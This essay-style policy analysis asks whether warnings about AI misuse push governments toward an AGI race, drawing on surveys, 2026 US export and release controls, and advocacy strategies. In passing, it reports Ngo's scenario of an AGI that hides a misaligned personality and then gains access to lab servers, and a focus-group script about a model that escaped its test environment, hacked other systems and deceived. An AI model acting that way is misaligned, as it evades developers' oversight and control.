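Mowshowitz's estimates help show how much this matters. He put the chance of solving alignment at perhaps 10 percent with little extra time and 40 percent with several years to spare, while stressing how unsure he was. Using his figures, the chance of success is

10% + 30% × (chance of a long lead) × (chance of spending it on safety).

If the Project had a 50 percent chance of producing a long lead and officials were certain to spend it, the chance of success would be 25 percent. If they were only 50 percent likely to spend it, the chance would fall to 17.5 percent. An official who wanted to improve the odds would therefore have as much reason to work on binding rules about when to stop as on getting ahead. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considered what would happen if the US government centralized AGI development, and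 identified four priorities and seven safety features that could reduce the danger.

Officials would also need to know when to stop. Ngo described an AGI that develops a hidden, misaligned personality during training and behaves well until its developers put it to work writing code inside the lab. It could then get access to the lab's servers, and the developers might not know anything was wrong. Even with a two-year lead, they could use the time to fix the problem only if they noticed it.

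It is also unclear how much the Project would speed up AI. Futerman thought superintelligence might cost so much that companies couldn't afford it without government help, in which case the Project would take away years that researchers would otherwise have had. Mowshowitz was almost certain that companies would pay for a $100 billion cluster themselves, and less sure about a trillion-dollar one. He didn't think the Project would obviously be faster than competition among companies. If he was right, the Project might affect the danger mainly through better security and who was in charge, rather than speed. This uncertainty weakens the simple version of Bensinger's worry, in which a frightened government joins the race and everything goes faster.

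### Forecasts that change what they describe

Aschenbrenner said his main claim was descriptive, that the Project was coming whether anyone liked it or not. He left open when it would begin, which allies would join, and whether it would be competent. He reasoned that if a government project was inevitable, it would be better to start early, because officials would have time to secure the labs before the intelligence explosion.

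But he also called the Project "the only sane" option and told readers they would have a duty to join. Someone can accept the forecast without accepting the recommendation. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes the forecast as well. It argues that the Manhattan Project is a poor analogy for most military technology, and asks which hard step the US could keep China from copying. It considers software that turns a model into a useful agent a poor candidate, because a few engineers at the author's startup built a fairly good version in a few months. If the hard step is making chips or building enormous data centers, export controls might do more to hold China back than a secret laboratory would.

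Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's observations but thought that the predictions and proposed solutions drew readers toward catastrophe. He summed up his objection as "Maps pull the territory" and advised people to be careful which maps they summon. A commenter gave the example of a map that shows a town where none exists. If merchants and customers all travel there expecting a town, they may found one. Similarly, an American official might start a crash program because he has read that China will, and Chinese officials might then respond to the American program.

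Mowshowitz made a similar criticism of the decision to publish, which he wrote "could wake up all sides and make cooperation harder" and so risk causing the crisis that Aschenbrenner wanted to prevent. In his view, Aschenbrenner treated everyone else's choices as fixed and didn't ask whether such reasoning made the race likely, since people in Beijing could read the same argument and reach the same conclusion about America.

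Futerman called the series "performative", meaning that it helps bring about the danger it describes. He based this on securitization theory and on Nathan Sears's finding that attempts to protect humanity tend to fail when national rivalry takes over. Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Only one of the seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to AI's threat to humanity, while three referred to a race with China. In his view, Aschenbrenner had presented the US as what needed protection and China as the threat.

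The word counts are only weak evidence. A long work about national policy will naturally mention national security, and Aschenbrenner can describe an AI escaping control without using the word "humanity". His own statements support Futerman better. He wrote that what most kept him up at night was the scenario of an adversary stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion, rather than the explosion itself.

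The simplest defense of the series is that people should publish what they believe to be true. In the discussion of Kulveit's post, one commenter accepted that publication might have made a race more likely but didn't think publishing was inexcusable, because such effects are hard to predict and trying to say true things has value. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Mowshowitz praised Aschenbrenner for writing down in great detail what he actually believed, so that others could compare arguments. Alignment pessimists would have trouble rejecting this defense, since Bensinger had given Dai much the same answer about MIRI's message.

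The defense works better for some of Aschenbrenner's claims than for others. Security at AI labs is weak whether or not anyone writes about it, and by writing about it he gave the labs a reason to fix it. A prediction that the US and China will race is different because it concerns what some of its readers will do. A rumor that a healthy bank is about to fail can make it fail, and the person who spread the rumor can't defend himself by pointing out that it came true. An author can still make such a prediction honestly, but has more reason to say what would prevent it. Aschenbrenner's chapter on China discusses a treaty in only a paragraph and a footnote.

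Some critics also noted that Aschenbrenner, as an investor in AGI, stood to profit if readers believed AGI was near. Mowshowitz doubted that money was his main motive, since he had given up almost a million dollars in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign the company's exit documents. Another commenter questioned Aschenbrenner's consistency, pointing out that if a race with China was coming and the winner mattered so much, posting the strategy online could help Beijing as much as Washington.

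The series' responsibility for later calls to race also depends on how new its ideas were. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wider public, so officials might well have heard it from someone else. But one forum commenter worried that if the series was the national security community's first introduction to superintelligence, the idea of a contest between nations might stick before anyone there had thought about alignment. Futerman later wrote that people connected to US politics had told him the effect might be worse than he had feared, though he gave no details.

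## What publics and governments have done with security messages

Researchers can't run controlled experiments on governments, but they can show members of the public different messages about AI and compare their answers. Bensinger worries about how officials will react, but if voters react the same way, hearing about a dangerous rival should make them more eager to race, and politicians who promise to race should benefit.

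### Messages about a rival

An early test appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe on their survey of 2,000 American adults. All participants first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The rest read one of three short news articles:

- A nationalist article quoted a National Security Council official and argued that the US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
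- Another article quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely.
- The last gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

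The nationalist article barely changed people's answers. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The one quoting Hawking had little effect, so adding an appeal to all of humanity didn't help, at least in this wording.

This result is somewhat reassuring for people who warn about rivals, but less than it seems. The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of first hearing about one. Participants may already have been as worried about China as a short article could make them.

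Many of them also saw no conflict between the two policies. Of those who favored cooperation, 29 percent also favored more military investment. Readers of Musk's warning were more likely to treat the two as alternatives. Many people will apparently support both an arms buildup and a deal with the rival unless someone explains how one can interfere with the other.

A rival's behavior mattered much more in a Gallup survey. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, reported that 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI, while 48 percent opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53 percent supported developing them and 32 percent opposed it. This is fairly good evidence that fear of a rival can make people want a dangerous technology for their own side. But the question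 was about weapons that their owners can use, and people might answer differently about an AI that could turn on its makers.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found something similar in a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the US and China. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggested that some of these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. This is only a correlation, and believing that AI is beneficial predicted support more strongly. Control still mattered to respondents, since people in every country were least willing to accept weapons that kill without a human decision.

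*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment by two researchers on LessWrong who tried more dramatic messages. Participants imagined a crisis in which their national security team unanimously recommended a military strike, and 38 percent of those who read the story authorized it. Yet readers also expected more cooperation than a control group did. They put the chance of the US and China robustly pausing AI development within 100 years at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent in the control group. For a jointly monitored international project, the figures were 20 and 13 percent. These are forecasts, so they don't show that readers wanted more cooperation.

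*Mikko's Shortform* reports two experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, that directly measured support for cooperation. The first had participants consider whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence. The second asked them to decide, as president, whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither changed their support for cooperation, which was already high, though samples this small would miss a modest effect. In the second experiment, 90 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorized the attack, but the two groups supported cooperation about equally. A frightening story about a rival can apparently make people willing to attack it without reducing their support for cooperation.

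### When people have to choose

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent of Americans in June 2026 thought it extremely or very important for the US to be the world leader in AI. Americans were also three times as likely to say that China was ahead as to say that the US was, though many were unsure. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded from an October 2025 survey that the public and the government agreed on the goal of US leadership, "at least for now".

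But people who want to lead in AI may not be willing to give up safety for it. Change Research, a polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters about this tradeoff in April 2026. Swartz reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, voters had given a similar answer while also supporting efforts to slow China's progress. They seem not to want China to win, but also seem unwilling to accept unregulated AI at home to prevent it.

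The AI race also competes with jobs for voters' attention. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked which of two priorities the government should put first. Fifty-eight percent chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, and 20 percent chose helping American companies outcompete the rest of the world. The second option was worded unfavorably, since it mentioned companies profiting while eliminating American jobs, but even Trump voters preferred the first by about two to one.

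These results weaken one version of the worry, that a frightened public will push its government into a race. They are weaker evidence about officials, who get classified briefings and are responsible for national defense. Officials can also race without much public support, as long as voters care more about other issues.

### Messages about losing control

A June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters shows how different wordings fare. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked about several measures, some of which would suit a government worried about security and others a government worried about loss of control:

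| Measure | All voters in favor | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% | 84% | 83% |

The security wording was the least popular and divided the parties most. On this evidence, a campaigner doesn't need to mention foreign enemies to win over Republicans. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions behind the last two rows asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. People tend to agree with such statements, and few will say that Congress should ignore a serious risk.

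The same survey is less encouraging for alignment pessimists who want a halt. Given a choice between mandatory standards and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, 66 percent of respondents chose standards and 21 percent chose the ban. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17.

People can also agree that a danger is serious without acting on it. A voter might think Congress should prevent loss of control of AI, for example, but never write a letter about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most.

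A real example can make the danger more believable. In July and August 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held two rounds of focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script relied on warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. The second script instead described an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious found that this had a sizable persuasive effect. Many participants were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

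The second script also covered misuse, warning that people could use AI to cause catastrophes or gain control over others, and then that AI could become a threat by itself. Participants still grew more open to regulation, so mentioning misuse doesn't always overshadow a warning about loss of control. Some conservative men raised the standard objection that nothing would bind China if the US regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

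Focus groups can't measure how common such reactions are, and Engagious changed both the whole script and the participants between rounds. None of these studies randomly assigned people to a misuse warning or a misalignment warning and then asked whether their country should build superintelligence first, which would come closest to testing Bensinger's claim.

### What officials feared and what they did

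For governments, the only evidence is what they have actually done. The worry leads to three predictions: that governments told about bad actors will join a race, that they will take over leading AI developers, and that capabilities will advance faster as a result. The main measures since 2024 fit these predictions only in part:

| Measure | Threat behind it | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
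| Commission's call for a US AGI program, November 2024 | China getting AGI first | Would speed it up, but Congress did not create the program |
| Renaming of the British AI Safety Institute, February 2025 | Criminals and hostile states | No direct effect |
| Renaming of the US AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | Weapons, hacking and foreign AI | No direct effect, though it came with a promise of fewer limits |
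| US order on early access to models, June 2026 | Hackers and theft by adversaries | Can delay a release |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Models reaching the wrong users | Took both models away from users for almost three weeks |
| China's proposed AI export controls, October 2026 | Misuse, among other concerns | Would restrict exports |
| US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | China's access to computing power | Slows Chinese companies |
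| Reported request to pause cryptography research, December 2026 | Weaknesses in encryption | Would pause one kind of research |

The measures officials have carried out mostly restrict who can use AI or its components. Officials did not carry out the proposal that best fits the prediction that warnings speed up a race.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted Congress to authorize the executive branch to sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the Pentagon give AI projects top priority for supplies.

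Aschenbrenner's essays may not have caused the commission's recommendation, though it came five months after them. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to watch China, and the commission would probably have treated a powerful new technology as part of the rivalry with China whatever anyone wrote. The recommendation also didn't bind Congress, which did not set up the program. In November 2025, President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI for scientific research at the Department of Energy, not to build AGI.

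The administration did adopt the language of a race. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, as RAND noted, begins by saying that the US is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Such language can speed up development without a government project, by making regulation look dangerous. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argued that tying AI leadership to national security creates a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because it turns policy choices into questions of survival. When the government asked for comments on the plan, OpenAI urged that the plan aim to strengthen national security, and Google described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle.

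These companies had commercial reasons to oppose strict rules, so they may have used the fear of China as an argument without being motivated by it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes much of the race story to industry. It also says that, after ChatGPT appeared, members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas closely resemble what alignment pessimists had been saying for years about superintelligence. Officials could adopt them without accepting that the winner would lose control of the AI. They combined these ideas with the existing rivalry with China, which led to a policy of denying it chips.

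The US imposed its first broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The talk of AGI that followed may have strengthened the controls, but it can't have prompted them.

### Two institutes with new names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the US soon followed. In February 2025, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to test for similar dangers and examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would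 no longer face such limits.

Both governments therefore moved from a broad idea of safety toward misuse. The pessimists had feared roughly this would happen to their message, but the effects differed between the two countries. The British institute kept working on misalignment, and in July 2025 it announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, so a change of name evidently doesn't have to divert attention from loss of control. In the US, the change came with a general campaign against regulation. The new administration had opposed its predecessor's AI rules from the start, so a preference for fewer rules is probably enough to explain the change.

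### Mythos and the June 2026 measures

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to vetted partners doing defensive work. Until then, the Trump administration had seemed to oppose restrictions on leading labs because it wanted them to outcompete China. After this misuse warning, some members of the administration began to say that a degree of regulation might be prudent, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*.

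On June 2, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It names attacks on American computer systems, theft of American technology by adversaries, and criminals who use AI for hacking, but doesn't mention AI escaping human control. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) came closer in a summary, warning that models can carry out complex cyber operations "with minimal human input", but it was still concerned about the operations rather than a loss of control.

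Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), an earlier draft that the president refused to sign allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. One reaction in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a fairly major win for those in the administration who worried about safety and a loss for those who wanted to accelerate.

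Ten days later, the government stopped relying on voluntary cooperation, and the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The public lost access to the models. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

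Anthropic restored access on July 1. Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach someone who isn't supposed to have it. Lutnick also said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Pessimists had made that word famous as a term for whether a model does what its makers intend, but Lutnick gave it a misuse framing, using it to mean that the model served his country.

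Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps added up to a licensing system that Congress had not explicitly authorized. He quoted an Axios report that the administration gave GPT-5.6 the "green light" on July 8. By early August, the government had reportedly finished its framework for early access, but it refused to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it.

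So a government committed to racing responded to a loud warning about misuse by holding back its own companies' products. That counts against the simplest form of Bensinger's prediction. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) even raised the concern that the limits would slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

But these measures offer little reassurance to an alignment pessimist. They delayed releases by a few weeks at most, and the June order doesn't limit how powerful a model a company may train. A company waiting for approval can keep working on the next model, much like the secretive lab Campos described. The order also keeps "global AI dominance" as a goal. The administration was already encouraging companies to go as fast as possible, so any extra urge to race that Mythos created would be very hard to detect.

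It is also unclear whether fear of misuse caused the June 12 letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak apparently triggered it, but that it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The later request to OpenAI is some evidence of a broader concern, because the Pentagon had signed a contract with that company.

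### Chips, exports and encryption

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is easier to interpret. Chinese companies had been getting around American export controls by renting computing power in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the US now requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

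In this case, fear about who holds the technology has slowed AI development, but only in China. Whether this helps with misalignment depends on whether the US uses its larger lead to work on safety, which Futerman doubted it would do under the Project. The lead may also disappear if China responds with a crash program to make its own chips.

On October 16, China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that one stated aim was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology that is already public and doesn't cover access through websites or apps, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. These terms don't slow research inside China. The proposal shows that a government can respond to misuse by restricting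 who gets AI, without announcing a race, though a government protecting a national advantage would propose much the same controls.

The most recent case goes furthest against the prediction of faster capability work. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Both labs had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. If the report is right, American security officials asked American companies to pause progress in one area even though foreign labs might continue.

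Under the request, any further work would also go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The agency both protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, so it has good reasons to slow the spread of such discoveries and to want them for itself. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the labs said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

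### Contacts between the rivals

Talk of bad actors seems to have made talks between rival governments more likely at least once, in 2026, which suggests that it doesn't always push governments toward racing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview during a summit that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". As quoted by ChinaFile, he wanted a protocol of best practices to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get ahold of these models". The feared actors were terrorists and criminals, who threaten both countries.

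A promise to talk is a modest result, and the protocol Bessent described would keep powerful models in the hands of the two governments and their companies without requiring either side to slow down. Still, officials who have met to discuss one danger might find it easier to raise another. In the same week of November 2024 that the congressional commission called for a race to AGI, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

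Researchers have kept up more regular contact than governments. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, people from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare rules for advanced AI and discuss international coordination. The article also reports that the two governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. Such meetings could make a later agreement easier to write, but they don't restrain anyone yet.

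Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's survey thought that, of five problems in AI governance, the US and China were most likely to cooperate on aligning AI with human values. On average, they put the likelihood at 48 percent. Their lowest estimate, 40 percent, was for cooperation on preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties, where the two governments disagree about what counts as misuse.

### How Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done

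Aschenbrenner predicted that officials would react late and then quickly, and events in the spring of 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. Within about two months of the announcement of Mythos, an administration that had campaigned against AI regulation was controlling the release of leading models. He was also right that Washington would come to see the most advanced models as a security matter and would not leave decisions about them entirely to companies.

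Hacking ability and an apparent jailbreak did more to bring about the 2026 measures than any fear that China would reach AGI first, which was the trigger he had emphasized. The measures relied on existing executive powers, not on the huge spending by Congress that he had expected.

His central forecast, that the leading labs would merge into the Project by 2027 or 2028, isn't due yet. In December 2026 they were still separate, competing companies. Government control over releases is a step toward the Project because it gets companies used to asking permission. But it is also an alternative to the Project, because a government that can stop a dangerous release by letter has less need to run the lab.

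Public ownership of AI companies has meanwhile become popular for reasons unrelated to a foreign enemy. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that 69 percent of 1,690 American adults surveyed supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund, and it links this support to layoffs in the technology industry. If the US ends up owning part of its AI industry, fear of misuse may have had little to do with it. The proposal also concerns who receives the profits, and a fund that earns money from AI could come to favor faster development.

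Aschenbrenner's forecast about China is harder to judge. Most of his case for hurrying depended on a determined Chinese effort to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observed in October 2026 that China wasn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the US to it. This doesn't prove him wrong, because a secret program would look much the same from outside. But American officials have been describing a race for years, and a Chinese leader who wasn't planning to race in 2024 could easily have read since then that China is already racing.

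## Choosing which dangers to stress to policymakers

Governments have responded to warnings about AI in such different ways that their record can't tell a campaigner what to say next. People who brief officials have had to choose anyway, and they have mostly made one of four choices:

| What officials hear | Why say it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help people make weapons and hack computers | Officials already understand these dangers | They may decide to get the technology first |
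| People could lose control of AI | A country that loses control gains nothing by winning | Officials may find it far-fetched |
| AI will cause a national security emergency | It gets attention quickly | Officials may think of China |
| As little as possible | A government that understood AI's power might seize it | Officials may learn about it from someone else |

### Starting with weapons and cyberattacks

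In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container into a White House office building to brief officials. TIME reports that the container held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if combined correctly. Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe, along with ideas about the best weather and targets for an attack.

An official can worry about those test tubes without accepting any forecast about superintelligence. Governments also have staff whose job is to deal with such threats. In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan said AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign actors". Her office was already studying the problem at the president's request, focusing mostly on chemical and biological weapons.

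Organizations that worry about loss of control have also warned policymakers about misuse. Max Tegmark called the race to AGI a suicide race, and the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, also advises US officials on misuse, as in its *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a Washington roundtable on deliberate misuse of AI and biology that the institute helped hold in June 2025. So a group can warn about misuse without wanting anyone to race.

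Some people hope that dealing with familiar dangers will prepare officials for stranger ones. Dario Amodei told lawmakers that long-term risks are abstract and distant, and that it may be best to start with "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". Bensinger objected that "long-term" and "distant" were misleading words from someone who expects extremely powerful AI within a few years.

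Some evidence suggests that discussing misuse doesn't lead officials to consider loss of control. The head of a think tank that briefs European officials wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had made it easier to talk to ministers' staff about cyberattacks, but that "people stopped there". He also noted that a recent G7 ministerial declaration covered cyberattacks and weapons but left out loss of control. The American order of June 2026 also left it out. A few months may be too short to judge, though, and officials might have ignored loss of control even if nobody had mentioned hacking.

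### Starting with loss of control

The main argument for telling policymakers about loss of control first is that officials who have heard mostly about misuse tend to think the US should get the technology first. A commenter made this argument under Bensinger's June 2024 response to Aschenbrenner. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy similarly wrote that many American policymakers had heard they should fear AI because of bioweapons, but had never heard a clear argument about AI taking over.

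MIRI published that strategy in May 2024, a week before Bensinger's response. Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, said that policymakers mostly work by compromise, which would weaken a law meant to save humanity until it no longer worked. MIRI therefore thinks officials will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, "including their children".

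Duleba gave several reasons for saying this bluntly. Many other organizations were already taking the diplomatic approach, though she said many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She thought audiences were tired of political messaging and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Above all, she thought only "the full unvarnished message" could bring about measures as drastic as those MIRI was asking for. MIRI accepted that some officials might dismiss it or stop inviting it, and hoped to keep a reputation for honesty.

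None of these reasons are about misuse or racing, so MIRI's official case for bluntness would hold even if Bensinger were wrong about how governments hear warnings about misuse. But the approach requires officials to believe a claim that many of them can't check. Duleba acknowledged this and hoped to reach their advisers, particularly people with experience in national security. MIRI also wanted to reach the public, because elected officials want to please voters, and technical experts, who could test its arguments.

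Unlike Casagrande with his test tubes, MIRI chose not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because it thought nobody could really demonstrate the most dangerous abilities until it was too late. That reasoning looks weaker now that the focus groups of summer 2026 have found the story of a model escaping its test environment persuasive.

Extinction is also a hard subject to campaign on. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't relate the end of humanity to anything in their own lives. Officials may be different, since some of them think about disasters as part of their jobs. ControlAI, a campaign group that talks openly about extinction, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. By mid-2026, about 40 members of the US Congress had publicly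 discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Some of this progress must be due to AI becoming much more impressive over those three years.

MIRI's own effort was small. Its communications team had two people at the start of 2024, one of them Bensinger, according to its recap of the year. If officials still mostly ignored loss of control, that is weak evidence of how they would respond to a large campaign.

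### Calling it a national security emergency

Another commenter on MIRI's strategy suggested a compromise. In the commenter's experience, American policymakers see little difference between a technology that "causes a national security crisis" and one that "kills literally everyone". The commenter would therefore tell them that AI could cause a national security emergency or overthrow the US government, and then explain how an AI could take over.

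The commenter held this view only weakly and saw that an official who hears "national security emergency" may picture a war with China. But a listener who hears "kills literally everyone" could think of a virus made by terrorists, so both phrases leave misalignment mostly unexplained.

The commenter's suggestion "overthrows the US government" seems safer than the other, "national security emergency", which is more likely to do harm if the meeting ends early. The first phrase at least leads officials to ask who would do the overthrowing, and the speaker can answer that the AI would. Officials can also see from it that they have something to lose from their own country's AI.

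The Center for AI Safety, which organized a 2023 statement on extinction risk, has gone further in adopting the language of security. Its sister organization, the CAIS Action Fund, promoted *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, the center's head, wrote with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a third author. The strategy rests on deterrence, nonproliferation and competition, and the fund's director said policymakers should act on it partly "to ensure U.S. leadership".

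Officials can recognize all of those ideas from nuclear policy. But competition and leadership also fit a contest between nations, so Futerman's objection in *Against Aschenbrenner* applies to them too. Bensinger's comparison of superintelligence to a doomsday device avoids this problem because it includes the danger from the start.

*Adversarialness, honesty, attribution*, a forum discussion of how to talk to people in Washington, proposes a similar order. Advocates would first tell officials, in terms they can follow, that humanity's survival is at stake, and then explain how the proposals would help with the officials' more immediate concerns. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, also recommends looking for proposals that serve goals governments already have. She insists that the benefits must be genuine, and warns against introducing safety measures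 "under false pretenses". By this standard, a campaigner who wants a worldwide halt shouldn't present it as a way to beat China.

### Telling governments as little as possible

Thane Ruthenis argues for near silence in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (2022). In this post, an "exfohazard" is information that leads to bad outcomes if much of society knows it. "Hyperexistential" refers to futures worse than extinction, such as a permanent tyranny that tortures billions of people.

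Ruthenis imagines that researchers have learned to make an AI pursue any goal they choose. Describing a wonderful world to an AI would take a huge amount of precise information, and describing a hellish one would take about as much, so tools good enough to build the first could also build the second. An AI built with poor tools would probably kill everyone, but if the tools were good, the outcome would depend on who used them. Ruthenis thinks that most governments, and most of the public, would make choices that led to something worse than extinction.

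Ruthenis wants to keep governments from learning that an aligned AI could impose anyone's values on the whole future. An official who understood this might ask "aligned to whose preferences?" and like the idea that the answer could be his own. Ruthenis would still tell officials that more powerful AI will have bad results, without explaining exactly why, and thinks this could be enough to get regulations that slow AI down. Ruthenis also accepts giving full explanations to a few people, such as the heads of leading labs.

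This is the most extreme form of the fear of misuse, but it leads to secrecy, whereas Campos's version led to speed. It also depends on trusting somebody. Ruthenis wanted a small group of thoughtful altruists, probably from the online community reading the post, to make the final decision, and admitted to feeling like a "supervillain" for saying so. This resembles the "Good Guys" reasoning that Bensinger expected from governments. A commenter replied that the real task was to make sure nobody ever gets a moment of total control.

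The advice is also out of date. It might have worked while governments could learn about superintelligence only from people worried about alignment, but by 2024 a congressional commission was calling for a race to AGI. If people worried about alignment stay silent now, the main effect is that officials hear from someone else. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. A vague warning that AI will turn out badly also leaves officials to guess the reason, and they may well blame a foreign country.

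### The 2026 dispute over candor

In 2026 Bensinger started an argument about how openly people should talk about AI risk. He accused many effective altruists, particularly those around Anthropic and the funder Open Philanthropy, of spinning what they said to gain influence instead of saying what they thought. He argued that society can't make sense of an issue if specialists visibly shade the truth for reasons outsiders can't follow.

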